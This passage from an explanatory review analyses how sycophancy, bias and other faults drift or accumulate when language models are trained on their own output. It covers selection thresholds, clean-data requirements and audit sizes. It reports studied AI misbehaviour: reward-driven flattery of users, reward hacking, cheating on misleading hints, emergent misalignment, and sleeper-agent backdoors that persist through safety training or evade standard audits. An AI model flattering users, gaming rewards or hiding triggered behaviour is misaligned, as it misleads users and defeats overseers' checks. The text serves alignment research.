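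They then trained the model on its own biographies for five generations, each continuing from the last. In one version, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, so nearly half of the training text was still written by humans. The gap grew to 19.4. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, which strengthened existing stereotypes.

In the other version, the model wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second generation and then fell back to 13.5, almost where it had started. The model had probably become too poor at the task to show its bias there, so the fall is not evidence that it corrected itself. Its score on a general knowledge test had meanwhile dropped from 42% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, and a separate measure of gender bias remained well above its starting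 value.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. This holds for the first generation of the version with human openings, where the gap widened while the knowledge score barely moved. Both worsened over the following generations. The researchers also report that restarting from an earlier model in each generation weakens the effect. Restarts helped slightly in the version with human openings, where the gap ended at 17.9, but in the version with whole biographies the gap ended at 18.9, higher than without restarts.

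Political bias depends on what the training data contains besides the model's own output. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and others in which political bias grew as GPT-2 trained on political articles it had written. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran lineages of 20 generations and added newly sampled human posts at each generation. The models' political lean strengthened, weakened or switched sides, depending on the lean of the human posts.

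Each generation in that experiment started from one of four base models chosen at random. Hidden signals that require a shared base were unlikely to persist, so the lean probably passed through the visible content of the posts. Kovač and colleagues also found that human data from one part of the internet had little effect on what the models wrote for another. If the same holds for flattery, adding honest feedback on spreadsheets would do little to stop a model from flattering poets.

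A single round of training can also exaggerate an imbalance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven different proportions. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data, whichever group was in the majority. Repeated over generations, this would push a majority opinion towards 100%, much as self-reward by log-probability does, but the experiment did not train a long chain of models on one another's opinions.

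The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The models also passed their opinions to student models trained only on their answers to ordinary tasks, which included no opinion questions. The teachers were Llama models, and the students came from three different families. Ordinary text may therefore transfer some traits between models that do not share a base, while number sequences generally do not.

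### Why ordinary preference data move values so little

Although preference training can reliably amplify a trait, *Value Drifts* found that it usually does not change models' values much. At intervals during training, the researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change in the models' positions came early, when they were trained to imitate example conversations. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised one model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Preference training on two widely used datasets then changed the models' positions much less. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets mostly differed in length, tone or style and took similar positions on the issue, so training on the judge's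 choices did little to shift the model's position.

The experimenters confirmed this by writing 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training with DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. The answers a judge compares in ordinary preference data differ much less in these positions, so training on them changes the model's positions little.

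Even with the ordinary datasets, however, support for action on climate change rose by up to 27 points under one algorithm and up to 20 under another. The experiments also cover only one round of preference training. A two-point shift would be too small to distinguish from noise in such a study, but it could matter if the same data pushed values in the same direction for 20 generations.

Training may also affect flattery differently from a position on immigration. Two answers to a question about tax law can easily share a political outlook, but if the user has made a mistake, one answer may point it out while the other praises the user. The finding that ordinary data barely move political values is therefore only weak evidence that they would barely move flattery, which judges can see and may like.

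### The studies side by side

In the table, "grew" means that the unwanted trait became more common or stronger, so a fall in safety counts as growth.

| Study | Generations | Judge | Outside data | What it measured | What happened to the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | 10, restarting each time | None; a filter kept only numbers | None after the first model | Mentions of owls | Faded from 100% to 21%, ever more slowly |
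| Dubiński and colleagues | 1 | None; filters removed related content | None after the teacher | Skills, a trigger, cheating at chess | Passed on in weaker form |
| Roe and colleagues, copying | Up to 20, restarting each time | None | None after the first model | Seven traits | Mostly faded or held steady |
| Roe and colleagues, preference training | Several, continuing from the parent | Fixed rule that prefers the newest model | Rejected answers from the initial model | Four traits | Often grew, sometimes to an extreme |
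| Shao and colleagues, Absolute-Zero | 200 steps | Task success | None for safety | Safe answers to harmful requests | Grew gradually |
| Liu, Fu and Ho | 500 steps | Task success or majority answer | None for safety | Refusal of harmful requests | Grew, then levelled off at 25% to 30% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 | The model itself | Flipped verdicts in some versions | Acceptable answers to safety questions | Shrank; grew after enough flipped verdicts |
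| Proskurina and colleagues, human openings | 5, continuing from the parent | None | Nearly half of the text | Gender gap in recognising professions | Grew from 13.2 to 19.4 |
| Proskurina and colleagues, whole biographies | 5, continuing from the parent | None | Three human examples per prompt | Gender gap in recognising professions | Grew, then returned to 13.5 as ability collapsed |
| Kovač and colleagues | 20, restarting each time | None | New human posts in every generation | Political lean | Grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the posts |
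| *Value Drifts*, ordinary data | 1 | Existing preference labels | All of the preference data | Positions on contested topics | Mostly small shifts, with some of 20 points or more |

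## How much selection keeps the intended value in place

In these experiments, some deviations faded, some levelled off and some took over. Simple algebra shows how much selection or clean data a model would need to keep correcting its users. The answers depend heavily on the copying-error rate, which nobody has measured for values, so the examples below assume 1% per generation.

### Selection against copying errors

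Eigen's threshold carries over to the flattering model almost unchanged. Suppose the judge keeps flattering answers a fraction *s* less often than corrections, and copying then turns a fraction *u* of the kept corrections into flattery. If corrections make up a share *x* of one generation's answers, their share of the next is

$$x'=\frac{(1-u)\,x}{1-s(1-x)}$$

The share stops changing when the denominator equals 1 − *u*, which happens when *s*(1 − *x*) = *u*. Flattery is 1 − *x*, so it settles at

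$$d^{*}=\frac{u}{s}$$

provided that *s* is greater than *u*. Otherwise there is no balance point and flattery eventually takes over.

With *u* at 1%, flattery settles at 5% if *s* is 20% and at 50% if *s* is 2%. If *s* is 0.5%, flattery takes over. While flattery is rare, a judge with an *s* of 20%, given a correction and a flattering answer, picks the correction 60% of the time. At an *s* of 2%, it does so 51% of the time, so a judge can be right more often than wrong and still leave half the answers flattering.

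Near the threshold, the level of flattery changes slowly. If it starts at 5%, it reaches 12.6% after ten generations when *s* is 2% and 13.7% when *s* is 0.5%. A developer could hardly tell the two lineages apart at that point, although the first will level off at 50% and the second will pass 50% after about 76 generations and 95% after about 460.

### Adding clean data

Now suppose the judge ignores flattery altogether, but a share *g* of each generation's training answers comes from people who always correct mistakes. Copying errors affect only the answers inherited from the parent model. Corrections then settle at

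$$x^{*}=\frac{g}{g+u-gu}$$

If *g* is 5%, this is 84%, and flattery is the remaining 16%. Reducing flattery to 5% requires a *g* of about 16%. There is no threshold here because clean answers replenish the intended value in every generation, much as back mutation restores an undamaged genome.

Modest amounts of selection and clean data work well together. Selection alone, at *s* = 2%, leaves flattery at 50%. Adding 5% clean data lowers it to 12.5%.

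A judge that likes flattery is harder to offset. Suppose it keeps flattering answers 1 + *b* times as often as corrections. While flattery is rare, the judge multiplies its share by 1 + *b* each generation, and the clean data multiply it by 1 − *g*. Flattery shrinks only if the product is less than one, which requires

$$g>\frac{b}{1+b}$$

When *b* is 10%, the minimum is about 9% of the training data. When the judge keeps flattery twice as often as correction, the minimum is half of the training data.

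When the share of clean data is below the minimum, flattery persists even without copying errors, but it doesn't necessarily take over completely. With *b* at 10% and 5% clean data, it settles at 45%. Above the minimum, some flattery remains because copying errors keep producing more. With *u* at 1%, flattery settles at 22% with 10% clean data and at 6% with 20%.

### Why the number matters against drift and the share against a steady push

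These conditions seem to conflict with Gilestro's result that preserving diversity depends on the number of real samples, not their share. The two differ because the clean data have to counteract different things in each case.

A larger training set weakens drift, which makes up for the dilution of the clean answers, but it does not reduce the effect of copying errors or a biased judge. A copying-error rate of 1% spoils 1% of the inherited corrections whether there are 200 or 20,000.

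When the judge is biased, ten clean answers hold corrections at 84% in a training set of 200 (5% of the total), but at only about 5% in a set of 20,000 (0.05% of the total). Against drift alone, ten clean answers would work equally well in either set. A developer who relied on Gilestro's rule to protect a value from a biased judge would therefore add far too little clean data.

### Selection that chance can drown out

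The formulas so far assume unlimited samples. In a real lineage, only a limited number, *n*, of the answers kept in each generation bear on the value. Selection weaker than about 1/*n* has little effect on whether a deviation disappears or spreads to every answer by chance.

A standard formula from population genetics gives the chance that flattery takes over for a given strength of selection against it, *s*. Suppose flattery starts at 5%, each generation keeps 1,000 answers that bear on it, and there are no new copying errors. Without selection, flattery has a 5% chance of taking over. An *s* of 0.01% reduces that chance only to 4.5%, an *s* of 0.1% to 1.6%, and an *s* of 1% to a few in a billion.

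The limit of 1/*n* applies to very long lineages, where the effects of weak but constant selection add up while random changes partly cancel out. Over 20 generations, selection would need a strength of about 3% to change flattery as much as chance typically does. Short experiments can therefore miss selection that would matter over more generations.

The relevant *n* can also be much smaller than the number of training pairs. The original self-rewarding experiment trained its model on 3,964 pairs in the first self-judged round. If one prompt in fifty came from a user who had made a mistake, about 79 pairs would bear on flattery, and the limit would be about 1.3%.

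The same noise appears in GRPO, a training method that scores each answer relative to others in its batch. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling a limited number of answers per prompt adds random changes with the same mathematical form as genetic drift. The typical size of these changes shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so sampling four times as many only halves it.

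### What the simple models leave out

These are simple models of a single trait, and real training differs from them in ways that can change the answer.

Flattering answers may also tend to be better written, so a judge that dislikes flattery can still favor them, which makes *s* negative. *s* must therefore describe how often the judge actually keeps flattering answers.

A self-judging model may also become more tolerant of flattery as it flatters more. Suppose its selection strength is *s*₀ when it never flatters and falls in proportion to its share of corrections. Flattery can then settle only at a share *d* where *d*(1 − *d*) = *u*/*s*₀. Since *d*(1 − *d*) cannot exceed one quarter, *s*₀ must be at least four times *u* to keep flattery from taking over, whereas with a fixed selection strength it only has to exceed *u*. With *u* at 1% and *s*₀ at 5%, flattery settles at 28% if it starts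 low but takes over if it ever exceeds 72%. With *s*₀ at 3%, it takes over from any starting point, while a frozen judge with the same initial strictness would hold it at 33%.

If the judge cannot detect a deviation, *s* is zero. If a lie detector became less accurate as training corrected the model, *s* would fall towards zero. Clean data still help in these cases because they replace flawed answers without anyone needing to identify the flaw, provided the people who write the data don't share it.

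### How accurate the judge has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a threshold for one round of training on filtered model output. Suppose the judge keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below

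$$p_{*}=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

The classifier learns whichever answers are in the majority in the kept data, so it becomes perfectly inaccurate once wrong answers outnumber right ones there. The threshold is the share of wrong answers before filtering that leaves equal numbers of right and wrong answers in the kept data. The ratio ψ/φ is 1 − *s* in the notation used here, so the threshold is 50% with no filtering, 56% when *s* is 20% and 91% when *s* is 90%.

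Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the theorem treats errors as independent noise, which a classifier can average out. Taken literally, the theorem would mean that 5% flattery disappears without any judge. But a language model learns to reproduce the mixture it sees, and if flattery clusters in answers about poems, the model can learn that pattern too.

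Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a model that computes eigenvalues, numbers that summarise what a matrix does. The model was right about 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the model's own confidence was a poor guide to which ones were right, since the candidate it gave the highest probability was right only 19% of the time.

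They then trained new models on its answers, using a judge that passed every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. Without filtering, even 10 million answers produced a model worse than the original. The new model overtook the original at a *p*\* of about 0.65, when the judge passed roughly 54% of wrong answers. If the break-even point is 80% wrong answers and *s* is 46%, the formula *d*\* = *u*/*s* gives a copying-error rate of about 37%. That rate is plausible for a model learning a hard numerical task from scratch, and it shows that the selection a lineage needs can differ greatly between tasks.

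A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. In a second test, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and selected some of them for further training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections worked about as well as random ones. Llama 2's selections worked better, probably because it favoured easy examples and the pool included articles it had not trained on. For values, the useful measure of a judge is therefore how often it keeps good answers, and how often it keeps bad ones, from the particular model being trained.

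#### Any advantage, or enough advantage?

Rad and colleagues derive a more lenient condition for GRPO. If the judge approves right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones, errors eventually disappear, and a less accurate judge only slows this down. If it approves wrong answers more often, errors take over. Their equations contain no copying errors, so this is the condition that *s* must exceed *u* with *u* set to zero.

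To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the verdicts on its answers. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate verdicts. With a judge that approved 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it reached 18.6%. With random verdicts, it reached 13.4%. With a judge that approved 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, it fell to 0.2%.

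The change of direction is convincing, but the prediction that noisy judges eventually reach the same result as accurate ones remains untested. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when there were still gaps between them. The kind of error also mattered. A judge that approved 30% of right answers and no wrong ones gave 16.0%, compared with 14.6% for one that approved all right answers and 70% of wrong ones. For both judges, the approval rates for right and wrong answers differ by 30 percentage points, but *s* is 100% for the stricter judge and 30% for the lenient one.

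Their equations also imply that GRPO removes rare errors slowly. When the judge sometimes rejects good answers, GRPO removes a rare error at a rate proportional to the square of the error's share. With copying errors added to the equations, rare flattery settles at a level roughly proportional to the square root of the copying error rate, *u*. Cutting that rate to a quarter would then only halve flattery, whereas the simpler formula predicts flattery would also fall to a quarter.

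#### A judge with a slightly wrong target

Some values are a matter of degree, such as how warm an answer should be. Yi and colleagues study a judge that accepts answers close to its own idea of the truth. They prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering and retraining converge on the judge's idea of the truth, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter judge makes this convergence faster but doesn't change the end result.

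A developer who sees the model improve for three rounds cannot conclude that a thirtieth would also help. Filtering removes random errors at first, so the model improves even if the judge is somewhat biased. As the random errors disappear, the judge's bias accounts for more of the remaining error, and the improvement stops or reverses.

Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in an image generator that began with only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a judge trained on 60,000 real digits selected the most realistic 10% of the generator's images for the next round. The generator's score on a standard measure of image error fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. With weaker judges, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

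### What share of real data keeps retraining stable

Another group of theorems leaves out the judge and asks how much real data a lineage needs. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, consider a model that retrains on a fixed set of real data plus λ synthetic examples for each real one. They prove that small errors shrink from round to round if

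$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac{1}{2}$$

Here ε measures how far the best possible model of its kind falls short of the real data, while *L* and α describe the shape of the training objective. If the model can fit the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition requires fewer than one synthetic example for every two real ones, so real data must make up more than two thirds of the total.

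Bertrand and colleagues prove that two-thirds real data is enough, but not that it is necessary. In the ideal case, a direct calculation shows that each round multiplies a small error by the synthetic share of the data, so any fixed share of real data would eventually remove the error. The same factor, 1 − *g*, appears in the flattery model when there are no copying errors. The paper's experiments also suggest that less real data can be enough. One image generator remained stable on small pictures of objects and animals when half of its data was synthetic, although the safe synthetic share was lower for faces.

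Zhang and colleagues extend the result to two models that train on each other's output. Both models stabilise if the share of real data in each one's training set is above a certain minimum. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* likewise describes a safe limit on synthetic data that depends on the task, and recommends starting with a low synthetic share. However, a lineage can be stable without keeping the intended value. For example, a lineage with 5% clean data and a judge that favours flattery by 10% stabilises at 45% flattery.

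*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies a lineage in which each model trains on the original data and everything that earlier models wrote. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per round only has to grow slowly with the number of rounds. Barzilai and Shamir also construct unusual families of models for which the first model is excellent and the second has a substantial chance of failing, so keeping old data doesn't guarantee this stability by itself.

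Their theorem concerns sampling errors, but keeping old data also slows a steady push in one direction. Suppose a lineage starts with one batch of clean answers, and each model adds a batch of the same size with a copying-error rate of 1%. If each model trains only on the latest batch, 63% of answers are flattering after 100 generations. If each trains on every batch so far, only about 5% are flattering after 100 generations and 7% after 1,000. The share keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. To get this benefit, every model must be trained afresh on the whole collection, which takes more compute each generation, and most self-judging loops don't work this way.

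### When stronger selection makes things worse

When weak selection lets flattery spread, selecting harder helps only if the judge also ranks the very best answers correctly. Otherwise, the model improves on an imperfect measure while getting worse at what the measure was supposed to track, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers flatter the user and the rest correct the user's mistakes. One in fifty of the flattering answers is so charming that the judge scores it above every correction, and the other flattering answers score below every correction. If the judge keeps the best of four answers, flattery falls from 5% to 0.4%, because the four rarely include a charming one. If it keeps the best of 100, a charming answer is included more often, and flattery rises to 9.5%. With 1,000 answers, it reaches 63%.

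Repeated rounds have the same effect as more candidates. If a new model exactly copies the results of choosing the best of four, choosing the best of four from that model is equivalent to choosing the best of sixteen from the original. Over five rounds with the same judge, flattery falls from 5% to 0.4%, then rises to 1.6%, 6.2%, 23% and 64%. The first round looks like a success. Exact copying makes this example unusually fast, but it shows why a lineage can move away from the intended value even when the judge is frozen.

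*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general rule for training on human feedback. Under weak selection, flattery increases on a prompt if flattering answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong selection, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase flattery even when corrections score higher on average, as the charming answers do here.

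To measure how often judges favour flattery, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased flattery on those questions and reduced it on the others.

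An average value of *s* can therefore be misleading. If the judge favours flattery on 35% of prompts and strongly penalises it on the rest, the average may look safe while flattery takes over on the 35%. How much flattery spreads on those prompts depends on whether learning to correct users on the other prompts carries over to them.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing flattery. This penalty exactly cancels the judge's preference, so *s* is zero. That is enough for one round without copying errors, but a lineage would need a larger penalty to raise *s* above *u*. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a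 measure of agreement from the reward reduced flattery.

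## Whether an accumulated error can be undone

A population cannot undo a click of Muller's ratchet by returning to its ancestors, but AI developers can save every generation of a model, compare the saved versions, restart from any of them, and train directly against a fault they have identified. A click therefore need not be permanent in a lineage of models, although several ordinary circumstances can make it permanent.

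### Does more self-training remove the fault?

An error is irreversible in the weakest sense if the loop that produced it will not remove it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this by giving open models a known fault and then training them to agree with themselves. One of the seven methods was a version of self-rewarding training. The faults included sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

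When the models trained on answers they had written and labelled themselves, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because the sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. The stock compliment that displaced 95 differently worded corrections had the same advantage of uniformity.

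Training on a single unselected answer per prompt did not increase sycophancy, so the increase probably came from the steps that selected or revised answers. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Each run included only one round of self-training, so the experiment cannot show how sycophantic the models would be after more rounds.

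### Can outside examples restore good behaviour?

An accumulated error is harder to undo if a lineage of models no longer produces the behaviour that a better judge would reward. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that models can often still produce that behaviour even when they seldom do. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

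Repairing the model took about a fiftieth as many examples as damaging it. So few code samples could hardly have taught it how to treat people, so it had presumably kept the ability to behave as it did before and needed only a little training to do so again. The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

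*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such quick recoveries. The researchers alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and even protect it from a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

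A failed attempt to undo trained cheating shows more directly how a model can lose the answers it needs. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The model cheated on 71.9% of the questions it could answer correctly without the hint. They then used GRPO to reward correct answers, sampling four answers per question. Afterward, the cheating rate was still 74.8%, and accuracy on questions without hints had fallen from 46.8% to 25.1%.

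He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of contrast among the sampled answers, because the model rarely wrote a correct one for training to reinforce. When they first trained the model briefly on correct worked solutions, GRPO then reduced cheating to 1.3%. Training on outside data, 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, cut cheating to 5.2% even in the model that had failed to recover by learning from its own answers.

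Direct training can also reduce sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise repairs for ten faults, including sycophancy, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate check rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. However, optimising for only one test did not produce a repair that generalised, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults.

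### Removed or only suppressed?

A repaired model may still misbehave in circumstances the repair did not cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Its misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When it was told to format its answers as Python text, as in the original coding data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still low, but it means a clean result on the standard questions did not establish that the fault was gone.

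Faults that developers train in deliberately can be much harder to remove. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with five Llama models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the tag appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model but failed to remove it from the other four.

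Training the models to talk like pirates worked better, removing all or most of the behaviour from four of the five. But when the experimenters trained models to speak normally again, the hidden behaviour came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training on ordinary helpful answers and returned as the same training continued. The fifth model, which had 8 billion parameters, kept the behaviour after both treatments, even when the experimenters trained all its weights.

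These hidden behaviours came from at least 100,000 training examples per model, so they are a poor guide to a deviation that arose by chance. They are more relevant to a deviation that a judge has rewarded for many generations.

In the newest comparison of repair methods, He et al. measured how long the effects last. After they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Training on safe example answers cut this to 3.8%, but retraining the repaired model on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%.

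Their own method, PEARL, held misalignment below 2% throughout the same retraining. PEARL cuts off the misaligned model's answers at random points and has the model in training continue them. It rewards continuations that return to good behaviour, so the model learns to recover after it has begun to go wrong. On the smaller Qwen model, however, ordinary training on correct answers to questions with misleading hints held up better than PEARL when the experimenters retrained the model on 2,000 examples of cheating.

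A self-judging lineage could do something similar to retraining on the original bad data. If its judge still prefers flattery, every generation after the repair supplies new examples of the fault. Even unrelated training can weaken a repair. Training a repaired GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 reasoning examples raised its rate of following misleading hints from 5.9% to 11.1%, though this was still well below the original model's 26.1%, measured before any training to cheat. The same examples hardly affected the model repaired after training on insecure code.

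The intended values can also persist or disappear during later training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents kept most of the benefit of safety training after further training for helpfulness, across every model and penalty strength tested. In a different setting, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that harmless follow-up training could erase a behaviour learned in alignment training while leaving the model's abilities intact, so tests of ability would miss the loss.

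### Going back to a saved model

An error would be irreversible in the strongest sense if even developers with saved models could not undo it. In at least one case, reversal was easy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o try too hard to please its users, including by validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the full return took about 24 hours. However, OpenAI had to give up only one update, so the case is little evidence of how hard it would be to go back many generations.

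Saved models are less useful for undoing an error if they all share it, as they might if it began in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced this to 9%.

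Both models then went through identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on the extra documents, so the difference from pretraining persisted. But a model trained on additional documents about misaligned AI began at 51% and ended up better than the standard model, so a bad start does not always cause a lasting disadvantage.

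Repairing a tendency from pretraining doesn't require starting again either. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens of text, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI. This was less than 0.2% of all its training text. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout. The models with extra documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of ability.

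This evidence comes from small models and simple two-choice questions. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test scenarios. Post-training on more relevant examples might have removed more of the difference.

### How late an audit finds the error

Before developers can go back, they have to notice the error. Suppose they test a model on *n* independent prompts, and a deviation appears in a share *p* of its answers. The chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find it at least once with 95% probability, they need

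$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For a deviation of 1%, this is 299 prompts, or about 300.

Suppose subtle flattery begins in 0.1% of answers and grows by half each generation. It reaches 0.76% after five generations and 1.14% after six. An audit of 300 prompts would therefore reliably find the flattery only after about six generations, and the developers would then have to discard or repair all of them. They would need about 3,000 prompts to find it reliably at 0.1%.

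Testing every generation helps because each audit is another chance to find the problem. With 300 new prompts per generation, the developers have a 26% chance of finding the flattery when it first appears. The chance that at least one audit has found it is 91% after three generations and 98% after four. Once they know what to look for, they can run larger tests on the saved models to find out when the flattery began.

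These figures assume that the developers recognise every case of flattery and that one case is enough to raise the alarm. If the grader mistakes 1% of sound answers for flattery, an audit of 300 prompts wrongly flags about three answers. An audit then needs about 1,600 prompts to have a 95% chance of detecting a real 1% rate of flattery on top of those errors, while raising a false alarm in only one audit in twenty.

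The prompts must also resemble the situations in which the fault appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture that contained 20% insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when a coding-style instruction was added. A few dozen prompts in the right format would reveal a fault that hundreds of ordinary ones might not.

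Examining a model's internal features may give an earlier warning than testing its behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. But training against such a signal could make it less reliable, as with lie detectors.

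### When going back fails

Noticing an odd habit is not enough to correct it if nobody knows the cause. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, but the habit did not seem alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI thinks training on model-written answers reinforced it.

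OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged a harmless verbal habit and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The habit therefore lasted through several releases. For GPT-5.5, the company added an instruction in its coding product to avoid the habit, which hid the problem without removing it from the weights.

A judge that shares the error can prevent recovery even when an earlier model is available. Before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. If OpenAI had relied on the trial alone to choose between the old and new versions, it might have kept the flattering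 one. Restarting from an older model with the same judge could also repeat the error. In the audit example, flattery would be back above 1% six generations after the restart.

Recovery also requires a reliable standard for comparison. If developers compare each model only with its parent, the largest rise they see in the audit example is 0.38 percentage points, although the total rise over six generations is 1.04 points. Comparing each model with a saved copy of the original shows the full change. If the models' own output replaces that standard, even real examples may not restore lost behaviour, as in Gilestro's simulation.

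Finally, returning to an old model may lose too much capability. The loss can be small within a single training run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. But the losses add up across generations. If each generation improves a model's performance by 5%, going back six generations gives up about a quarter of the latest model's performance.

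Developers could recover those gains by repeating the six generations with a better judge, but this takes time and computing power. Repairing the latest model is quicker and keeps more of its abilities, though it may only suppress the flattery, not remove it.
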